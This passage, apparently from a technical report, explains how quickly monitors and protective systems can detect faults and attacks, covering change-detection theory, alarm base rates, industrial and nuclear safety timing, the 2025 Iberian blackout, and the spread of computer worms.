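This is the average delay when the readings before the fault are as unhelpful as possible. Lorden also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit as N grows, the first result of its kind, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. George Moustakides later proved that no method beats CUSUM on Lorden's measure, as Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) report in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*.

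Without a fault, the chance that the total reaches the threshold h falls roughly as e^(−h), so h has to be about ln(N) to keep false alarms N readings apart. A fault adds D to the total with each reading, so the total reaches the threshold after about ln(N)/D readings.

If a fault shifts the average by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. With one reading a second and one false alarm a year, N is about 31.6 million and ln(N) is 17.3.

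For δ = 1, D = 0.5 and the delay is 17.3/0.5 ≈ 35 seconds.

For δ = 0.1, D = 0.005 and the delay is 17.3/0.005 ≈ 3,460 seconds, or about an hour.

The formula somewhat overestimates the delay for small shifts. Ramtin and colleagues derive a more accurate version that replaces ln(N) with ln(ND), which gives a delay of about 40 minutes for the smaller shift.

Because the delay grows logarithmically, making false alarms much rarer adds little to it. Going from one false alarm a day to one a year adds only 12 seconds to the time needed to detect the larger shift, and going from one a year to one a decade adds another 5. But the delay keeps growing as false alarms become rarer, so a monitor with noisy readings can never eliminate them.

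Many faults grow instead of jumping to a fixed size. If a fault grows at a rate p per reading, the evidence collected by the time it reaches δ is about δ²/(4p). A monitor that weights its readings correctly therefore raises the alarm at about

δ = √(4p ln(N)).

A monitor that takes one reading a second detects a fault that doubles every 35 seconds when it reaches about 1.2 standard deviations, and one that doubles every day when it reaches about a fortieth of a standard deviation. When a fault grows more slowly, the monitor detects it at a smaller size and people have longer to respond.

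### Why more readings may not help

A faster sensor can greatly shorten the delay if its readings are independent, meaning that the error in one doesn't help predict the error in the next. At 1,000 readings a second, one false alarm a year means N is 31.6 billion readings between false alarms. ln(N) rises only to 24.2, while the readings arrive a thousand times faster.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay at one reading a second | Delay at 1,000 independent readings a second |
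|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2.3 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.1 | 58 minutes | 5 seconds |

Readings taken a millisecond apart are rarely independent. A gust of wind or a swirl of warm liquid lasts much longer than that, so it affects hundreds of readings in a row. If each reading has a correlation of ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over time, n readings carry about as much information about a lasting shift as

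n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.99, 1,000 readings are worth about five. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation then takes about 12 minutes, not 5 seconds. If the designer treats the readings as independent anyway, there will be far more false alarms than planned, because the monitor counts one chance fluctuation hundreds of times.

Taking readings more often does not help if they all share the same error. The control system at Milford Haven showed a closed valve as open, and checking it a thousand times a second would have given the same wrong reading. A different kind of measurement, such as the flow through the valve, would have added information.

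### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if real problems are rare enough. Suppose a computer network records a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events will raise about ten correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones.

Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.

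False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day.

Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / 1,009.9 ≈ 1 per cent.

Few people guess a figure this low, because they tend to overlook how rare the problem is. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to computer security. He imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each of which affected ten records. If a monitor flagged all 20 of those records and about one in every 100,000 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in every 1,000 harmless records, about 2 per cent would be real.

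Missing some intrusions affects this share much less. If the monitor flagged only 70 per cent of the intrusion records, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 66 to 58 per cent. A monitor's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether people should believe its alarms.

Axelsson argued from studies of industrial plants that most operators would lose faith in a monitor if half its alarms were false, although nobody had tested this in computer security. To show how intruders could exploit this, he cited old security advice that burglars should break in during normal operations, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one. A small security team could not investigate 1,000 false alarms a day even if it wanted to.

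A second, independent test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 99 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 9.8 real alarms and 10 false ones a day. Chip factories do something similar when they check flagged spots on a wafer with an electron microscope. But a second test adds little if it makes mistakes on the same events as the first.

A monitor can wait for more evidence of a lasting fault, but not of an attack that leaves a single record. In the CUSUM example, if the real fault occurs once a decade and false alarms come once a year, ten out of eleven alarms are false. Raising the threshold until false alarms come once a century makes ten out of eleven alarms real and delays detection of the larger shift by only 9 seconds.

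### Opponents who stay below the threshold

Unlike a fault, an attacker can adapt to the monitor. Ramtin and colleagues studied an attacker who knows how often the monitor may raise a false alarm and chooses the size of the change accordingly. If the attacker makes the change so small that N × D stays around 1, the delay grows in proportion to N instead of its logarithm, so the alarm for a real attack takes about as long to arrive as a false one.

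Suppose a thief takes money from a payment system whose total varies from second to second with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. The monitor checks the total every second and is allowed one false alarm a year.

| Stolen per second | Average time to alarm | Total stolen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 35 seconds | 3,500 dollars |
| 10 dollars | 40 minutes | 24,000 dollars |
| 2.5 cents | 5.5 months | 370,000 dollars |

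The lower two rows use Ramtin and colleagues' more accurate formulas. The patient thief gets away with about a hundred times as much as the greedy one. These times also assume that the monitor is set for the size of the theft, so a real monitor would usually be slower. Lowering the threshold would mostly produce more false alarms. Matching every payment to an invoice would work better for the company, because ordinary variation in takings couldn't then hide a missing payment.

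### When normal changes

A monitor's baseline for normal behavior also has to be kept up to date. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives weekday traffic peaks, holiday trends and gradual wear as examples of natural change. A monitor that never adjusts to these will raise false alarms every Monday or every December, but automatic adjustment may make a slow fault part of the baseline.

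A monitor that compares each reading with the average of the previous 24 hours can miss the bearing that warms by a tenth of a degree an hour. That average lags the current temperature by about 12 hours, so the difference settles at 1.2 degrees however hot the bearing gets. An alarm set at 2 degrees above the recent average will never go off, although the bearing is 17 degrees hotter after a week. A fixed upper limit on the temperature would catch the warming, as would a comparison with readings from the week the bearing was installed.

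An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Axelsson warned that someone could gradually train a self-learning monitor to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Its operators therefore need to keep some reference data that new readings can't change.

### Whether learned detectors escape these limits

To use CUSUM, engineers must specify what readings look like with and without the fault. Often nobody knows, so they train programs on past data to recognise normal readings and flag anything else. Many use deep learning, which fits a large network of simple calculations to the data. Some programs reconstruct each stretch of readings and others predict the next reading. A large error counts as a sign of trouble.

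Recent evaluations give little reason to assume that a more complex program will do better. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports that using the size of the raw reading as the warning score did well in its tests. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that, across recent research, simpler methods consistently beat more elaborate ones once researchers removed the worst test data and corrected flaws in the scoring.

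In *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), several older deep-learning methods scored between 19.0 and 27.6 on a standard collection of test data, while five other published methods scored between 41.6 and 72.8. The paper also found that dividing the data into stretches differently can improve deep-learning results, so the older methods' low scores may partly reflect how researchers used them. However, *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework* compared methods on 58 datasets and found that deep learning excelled on complicated real-world data, while classical statistics were good enough for regular seasonal patterns.

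These evaluations mostly measure whether a program finds an anomaly, not how soon. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured the delay and compared it with Lorden's limit. The task was to notice when a language model starts to make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Itkin counted the tokens, which are words or parts of words, between the first invented one and the alarm. The test used 2,700 texts, of which 943 contained a hallucination.

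Itkin estimated that each token carried about 3.5 units of information about the change. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is therefore

ln(100) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

The best learned detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on average to raise the alarm, compared with 31 for a simple statistical method that judged each token separately. But those averages cover only the hallucinations the detectors caught, which were less than a third of the total. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average rose to 56 to 66 tokens.

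Lorden's limit also applies to learned detectors, because training can't add information that the readings lack. Training can increase how much of that information the score captures. Itkin proved that a detector's delay is approximately ln(N)/I, where I is the information its score captures, and that I cannot exceed D. The learned score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units, which makes the delay 4.5 times the limit and explains most of the roughly ninefold gap. Adjusting the detector's confidence did not change this, and neither adding measurements nor changing the training goal helped noticeably.

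The limit of 1.3 tokens is optimistic because it treats successive tokens as independent. It also comes from one collection of texts and a simplified model of the data, although a different estimate gave a similar limit of 1.6 tokens. The allowed rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens was also high, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens and even one with no hallucination would set off about one alarm.

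## How do plants and power grids match protection to a fault?

Once engineers know how fast a fault develops and how soon a monitor can detect it, they can decide who or what should respond. They leave slow faults to operators, who can take account of circumstances that no designer foresaw. They assign fast faults to protective systems, which automatically bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a set limit. Each industry has its own rules for dividing faults between the two.

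### Process safety time in a chemical plant

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, relies on the process safety time. This is the time between a failure in the plant or its controls and the accident that follows if no safety system acts. It starts at the failure, so it is longer than the time budget, which starts only when something can detect the problem.

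A typical plant has four layers of protection. The control system keeps the process within its normal range. If that fails, an alarm alerts the operator to act. If the process keeps moving away from normal, an automatic shutdown closes valves or stops pumps. The last layer is often a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside forces it open.

An operator alarm is acceptable for a storage tank that fills slowly. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 50 square metres and a stuck valve lets in 1 cubic metre a minute more than flows out. The level rises by 2 centimetres a minute. An alarm sounds when the liquid is 1 metre below the overflow, and the automatic shutdown acts at 30 centimetres, so the operator has

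70 cm / 2 cm per minute = 35 minutes

before the shutdown. If it takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to work out the cause, 10 to send someone to close a hand valve and 1 to check the result, the response takes 23 minutes. That leaves 12 minutes to spare. The alarm should have its own level sensor, because a fault in the controller's sensor could cause the overfilling and also hide it. The plan also assumes that the operator isn't dealing with an alarm flood.

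An operator alarm is not acceptable protection for a gas vessel whose pressure rises by half a bar a second when its inlet valve sticks open. If the vessel normally runs at 35 bar and its limit is 50, the pressure reaches the limit in 30 seconds, which is the process safety time. An alarm at 40 bar leaves 20 seconds, which is too short for an operator to read it, find the cause and stop the flow.

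An automatic shutdown set at 42 bar has 16 seconds. Its response time is the sum of the times that its parts need:

0.5 s (pressure sensor) + 0.3 s (logic) + 4 s (valve closing) = 4.8 s.

The pressure then peaks at 44.4 bar or less. Many engineers allow the safety system only half of the available time, here 8 seconds, and keep the rest as a margin for slow valves and errors in the estimate. A larger valve that took 12 seconds to close would still stop the pressure at about 48 bar, but it would exceed the 8-second limit. The designer would have to choose a faster valve or set the shutdown at a lower pressure, where ordinary fluctuations would trigger it more often. In most such systems the valve takes up nearly all the response time, so a faster sensor would shorten it only slightly.

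### What a safety integrity level promises

A fast shutdown also has to work when it is needed. Safety integrity levels (SILs) limit how often it may fail.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
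| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers choose a level by working out how much risk the other layers leave. Suppose the gas vessel's inlet valve sticks open once every five years and its relief valve fails to open one time in 100. Without an automatic shutdown, the pressure would exceed the limit with no relief once every 500 years. If the company accepts this only once every 100,000 years, the shutdown must reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which requires SIL 2.

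If the operator had enough time to respond, the company could count the alarm as another layer. IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer that runs in the ordinary control system, as most alarms do. The shutdown would then need to reduce risk by a factor of only 20, or SIL 1. Because the operator has too little time, the automatic equipment must also provide the reduction the alarm would have provided, which makes it more expensive.

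The level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, and it depends on testing. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, so nobody knows that it has seized until a test or an emergency. If seizures happen at a rate λ and the company tests the valve at intervals of T, a seizure stays hidden for half an interval on average, and

chance of failure when needed ≈ λT / 2.

A valve that seizes once in 100 years and is tested yearly will fail about one in every 200 times it is needed. That uses up the gas vessel's whole failure allowance, leaving none for the sensor and logic. Testing the valve twice a year would cut its share to half the allowance.

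A SIL doesn't specify how fast a system must respond. A SIL 3 shutdown that took 20 seconds would be useless on this vessel. A SIL also doesn't limit how often the system shuts down a healthy plant, so many companies fit three sensors and shut the plant down when two detect a fault. A single faulty sensor then can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

### Machines that must stop before a hand arrives

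In a factory the hazard may be a press that closes on a worker's hand. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening, stops the press when a hand breaks a beam. The press takes time to stop, so the curtain has to stand far enough away. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning such safeguards, gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + D_DS + Z.

K is the speed of approach, which the standard sets at 2,000 millimetres a second for a hand and 1,600 for a walking person. T is the total time from the hand breaking the beam to the machine stopping. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them. Z is an extra allowance that some devices need, for example to cover the measuring error of a laser scanner.

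Suppose the curtain responds in 15 milliseconds, the control circuit in another 15, and the press stops 120 milliseconds later. If the curtain can detect objects 30 millimetres wide, fingers can pass some way between the beams, and the reach allowance is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. With no further allowances,

S = 2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 mm.

If the brake wears and the press takes 30 milliseconds longer to stop, the curtain has to move back another 60 millimetres. Factories therefore need to remeasure stopping times as machines age. Engineers can't slow the hand down, but here they can set the time budget by moving the curtain, and each extra 2 millimetres gives the machine another millisecond to stop.

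### The first half hour of a nuclear accident

Designers of nuclear plants allow operators much more time to respond than designers of chemical plants usually do. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, SSR-2/1, call for automatic action wherever a fault needs a prompt and reliable response. Designers may rely on operators only if there is enough time between detecting the fault and having to act, and if written procedures cover the action.

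The agency does not set the length of that interval. Germany's *Safety Requirements for Nuclear Power Plants* set it at 30 minutes for accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to control. In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 adds separate allowances for diagnosing the event, carrying out the action and waiting for the plant to respond. Appendix 18-A of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan, NUREG-0800, compares the time available with the time operators need, and treats a margin of less than 30 minutes as a reason for closer review.

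These intervals are long because diagnosis takes time. In their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that a control room crew would certainly not have diagnosed an unusual event after 1 minute, and that the chance of still not having done so would fall to 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30. These figures rest largely on expert judgement, so they give only rough support for a half-hour rule.

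People who act quickly can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water within about five minutes because they concluded from their instruments that the reactor system was too full. It was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and much of the core melted. The 30-minute rule allows operators to act sooner, but the plant must stay safe if they spend the first half hour finding out what has happened.

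### Clearing a short circuit on the grid

Power grids have far less time to respond. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a transmission line, a relay has to detect it and signal circuit breakers to disconnect the line. Some relays compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it. Others divide the voltage by the current to estimate how far away the fault is. Detection takes about 20 milliseconds and the breakers take about 60, so the line is disconnected after about 80 milliseconds.

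The limit comes from nearby generators. All the generators on a grid turn in step, and each rotor runs slightly ahead of the grid by an angle that increases with the power it delivers. During a severe short circuit close by, a generator can send out almost no power, but its turbine keeps pushing. The rotor speeds up and its angle grows by

πf P t² / (2H) radians

after t seconds. Here f is the grid frequency and P is the turbine's power as a share of the generator's rating. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning parts could supply the full rated power. With f = 50, P = 1 and H = 4, the angle grows by 19.6t² radians.

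Once the breakers open, the grid pulls the rotor back. It succeeds only if it can absorb the extra energy before the rotor moves too far ahead. If the line's loss doesn't weaken the generator's connection, the largest angle from which the rotor can recover is δ_c, where

cos δ_c = (π − 2δ₀) sin δ₀ − cos δ₀

and δ₀ is the angle before the fault. For a starting angle of 30 degrees, δ_c is about 80 degrees. The rotor gains those 50 degrees in 0.21 seconds, which is the critical clearing time. A fault that lasts longer makes the generator fall out of step, and its own protection then has to disconnect it.

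Simple human reaction time also happens to be 0.21 seconds, so a person waiting with a finger on the button would press it just as the time ran out. The automatic system clears the fault after the rotor has gained about 7 degrees. The margin is smaller if a breaker sticks, because a backup relay must wait to confirm the failure before it opens the neighbouring breakers. This can bring the total clearing time to 0.2 seconds or more.

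### Shedding load to save the rest

The grid also has to keep generation equal to consumption. If generators disconnect, the remaining ones slow down and the frequency falls, at first by

f ΔP / (2H) per second,

where ΔP is the missing share of the power. With H = 4, a grid that loses a tenth of its supply falls from 50 cycles a second at a rate of 0.6 per second. It reaches 49 in 1.6 seconds and 48 in 3.2 unless reserves slow the fall. A shortfall this large is unlikely across the whole European grid, but it can happen when one region separates from the rest.

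Relays therefore disconnect customers automatically, in blocks. In continental Europe, the rules require this to begin when the grid's frequency falls to 49 cycles a second and to cover nearly half the load by 48. Engineers decide the order in advance. Load shedding is well suited to a shortage of power, but Spain and Portugal faced a different kind of grid failure in April 2025.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

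Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after the voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation, reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people, for up to 16 hours in some regions. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as the first event of its kind.

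Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that equipment takes from an alternating current and gives back in each cycle. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry less power.

That happened after two episodes of oscillation in the half hour before the blackout. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain. The times below come from POWER and from the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

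| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 cycles a second, which investigators traced to power converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Slower oscillation between distant parts of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and voltages rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
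| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The next large disconnection came 19 seconds after the one in Granada, and the grid began to lose synchronism three seconds after that. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at the others. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid there was 417.9 kilovolts at the time, below even the 420 that most European countries allow.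 Relays inside a plant often measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer from the grid, where it may be too high while the grid operator's readings look acceptable.

Spanish rules also left little safety margin. They allowed the grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some generators disconnected below their required limit, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief rise pass.

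Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the cascade, because it responds to low frequency, and the frequency fell only after the cascade was well under way. Disconnecting load can also raise the voltage further. POWER reports that in the panel's simulations, more inertia (heavy spinning machinery) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized either.

### Controls that were manual or fixed

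Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but much of it was slow or did not respond to voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and they were switched on and off by hand. Operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to add the rest.

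Most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output regardless of voltage. Alalem Albustami and Taha estimate that when the plants reduced their output by 500 megawatts, they also stopped absorbing about 100 megavars. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, noted that Spain had for years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability.

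Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, but the panel found that several large ones reached the required level less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules set no required response time and no financial penalty for falling short. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that operators could not see the size of the reactive power shortfall in real time.

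Alalem Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the voltage in that time. People could have helped earlier by connecting more reactors after the oscillations or having more power stations running that morning.

An overvoltage relay usually waits for a set delay before it disconnects a plant, and cancels the disconnection if the voltage falls in time. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) treats that delay as the deadline for other equipment on the grid to lower the voltage. In its simulations, electronic compensators begin to respond after 20 milliseconds and a plant's own reactive power setting after 100 milliseconds. Manually switched reactors take 30 seconds.

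Disconnecting a load on a standard test grid raised the voltage at one plant above the limit of its relay, which had a delay of 160 milliseconds. With no response, the plant disconnected and nine others followed. When plants absorbed an extra 48 megavars, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have disconnected the plant, and no plant disconnected. Across 108 such events on four test grids, with relay delays of 160 milliseconds and one second, there were 1,363 disconnections without a response and none with one.

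If the relays acted within 20 milliseconds, no control could help some of the plants. For those plants, either the grid operator would have to keep the voltage lower beforehand or the owner would have to lengthen the relay's delay. A longer delay exposes the plant's equipment to high voltage for longer, so the owner and the operator may want different settings. The simulations covered only the first two seconds after each event, and the simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage dropped back below their limit. Many real relays reset only after a slightly larger drop, and the researchers found that this can change the reactive power required as much as the delay does.

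### Whose fault it was

Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, denies that it was at fault for the blackout. In a press release on the final report, the company stresses that at least nine generators disconnected incorrectly while grid voltages were within limits (Red Eléctrica, 2026). Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which means they plan for the loss of any single large element, and the company described this event as at least "N-9". It also blames conventional power stations for absorbing too little reactive power. Panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which the blackout did not happen when those stations absorbed more.

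The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional machines that turn in step with the grid. She also accused it of failing to correct a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings, as Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports. The Spanish government's inquiry supported part of each account. According to Strategic Energy, the inquiry found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten power stations to control the voltage and did not replace one that became unavailable the day before. It also found that some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the legal threshold.

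The simulations show that more absorption would have prevented the collapse, whether it came from the stations already running or from additional ones, so they do not settle the dispute. Red Eléctrica's N-1 argument is weaker than it looks, because the rule treats failures as separate events, and in this cascade each disconnection made the next more likely. The number of lost generators is therefore a poor measure of how many independent faults there were. But the company could not easily have foreseen the cascade if it did not know that some relays would act below their required limits.

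The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and its evidence has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, so the panel could not establish why their generators disconnected. Many clocks were also too inaccurate to show the exact order of events.

Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened 20 disciplinary cases in April 2026 against companies including Red Eléctrica, Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses*. The regulator said the cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to those companies, according to Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026). By October there were about fifty cases, and the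 regulator expected to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The first fines, proposed in December 2026, were for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator classed only three cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

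### What the panel recommended and what has changed

Most of the panel's recommendations would move voltage control from people to machines or give people more room to act beforehand. The panel wants renewable plants to respond to the voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor. It recommends a common operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts across Europe, which would widen the gap between normal operation and disconnection in Spain. It also says that owners should review their relay settings and that generators, especially small ones, should have to stay connected through brief overvoltages. Finally, it wants better real-time monitoring, and emergency systems that respond to fast voltage changes as well as to low frequency.

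Spain changed one of these rules in June 2025, before the panel reported, when the CNMC approved a revised operating procedure that lets renewable plants take part in voltage control. In a briefing that month, EPRI expected Red Eléctrica to start using the capability in the last quarter of the year. Red Eléctrica says many of the other measures are already in place or under way and that it will study whether the rest are practical.

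People still do much of the work of restoring power. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and operators had to supply those regions from neighbouring ones. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CNMC called on Red Eléctrica to exercise more control over the stations that restart the grid, and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

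## Can cyber defence keep pace with automated attacks?

In the Iberian blackout, each power plant that disconnected made others more likely to disconnect. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, spreads in a similar way because every machine it infects starts searching for more. Defenders learned from worms more than 20 years ago that an attack on a network can be over before anyone responds. Many intruders now target one organisation at a time, and the fastest also move within seconds.

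### How a worm spreads

A worm spreads faster when more infected machines are searching and more vulnerable ones remain to be found. Let I be the number of infected machines, S the number that are vulnerable but not yet infected, and N the two together. Then

dI/dt = βIS / N,

where β is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per second at the start. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases from which nobody recovers. At first S/N is close to 1, so the infection grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.69/β. Growth slows once the worm begins to run out of machines.

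The simplest worms try addresses at random. The internet of the time had 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. If each infected machine makes r attempts per second,

β = rN / 2³².

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second on average, so the equation gives a β of 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured one.

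Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, but the number infected doubled only every 37 minutes because the worm had to wait for a reply from each address it tried. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply, so it could spread as fast as internet connections allowed.

Suppose an administrator needs five minutes to notice a worm, work out what it is and block it. For Slammer, that is

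300 s / 8.5 s ≈ 35 doublings.

Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes only about 16 doublings. At its initial pace, the Slammer worm would have infected 90 per cent of its targets in under three minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it. The Code Red worm would have grown by about 10 per cent in five minutes.

Administrators at many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast by human standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) warns that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm itself. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the paper reports that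 the flood of traffic disrupted part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data terminals of an emergency call centre.

### How fast and how widely defenders must block

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulated how quickly an automatic defence would have to react to contain a worm. It compared address blocking, which discards all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which discards any traffic that contains the worm's code. The paper called a method completely effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95 per cent certainty.

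For a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 attempts a second, address blocking had to work within 20 minutes. The spread equation explains this figure. Each newly infected machine can attack others until defenders have detected it and passed on its address, which takes a reaction time R. In that time it infects about βR machines. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, so R must be less than

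1/β = 2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds, or 20 minutes.

Content filtering could take up to two hours to respond and still work, because filters can stop every copy of the worm using a single description of its code, while address blocking has to catch each infected machine separately. Faster worms leave less time for both methods.

| Attempts per second from each machine | Goal | Address blocking | Content filtering |
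|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 1 per cent infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | At most 10 per cent infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

If a worm makes 1,000 infection attempts a second, content filtering has to start within about two minutes. Slammer made more attempts than that but had fewer vulnerable machines to find, so in this model it spreads like a worm making about 830 attempts a second. Defenders would therefore have had roughly two minutes to stop it, even with filters everywhere on the internet.

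Moore and colleagues also tested partial coverage, since filtering everywhere is unrealistic. When three quarters of customer networks began filtering the Code Red-like worm after two hours, it still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by internet providers worked much better, because most traffic passes through a few large ones. When the 40 best-connected providers filtered the worm, infections stayed below 5 per cent.

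A worm ten times as fast still infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines even with the top 100 providers filtering, however quickly the filters started. The number of machines infected by such a worm doubles about every 83 seconds when nothing stops it. If 1 per cent of the paths between machines stay open, the worm spreads at about 1 per cent of that rate, but the number still doubles every 2.3 hours, or about ten times a day.

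The simulations assume that defenders identify the worm correctly and that its code stays the same. If every copy looks different, content filtering works no better than address blocking. The percentages also depend on a 2001 map of the internet, but faster worms would leave defenders less time to respond whichever map was used.

### Intruders who move within minutes

An intruder who gets into one computer usually wants to reach others, such as the server that holds an organisation's data. Breakout time is how long the intruder takes to reach a second computer. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. It reports a 65 per cent increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within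 four minutes of getting in, according to CrowdStrike's press release.

These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells software for stopping them. Its customers may not be typical. An average can also be far from the typical time, because a few slow intrusions can raise it a great deal, so more than half the intruders may well have taken less than 29 minutes.

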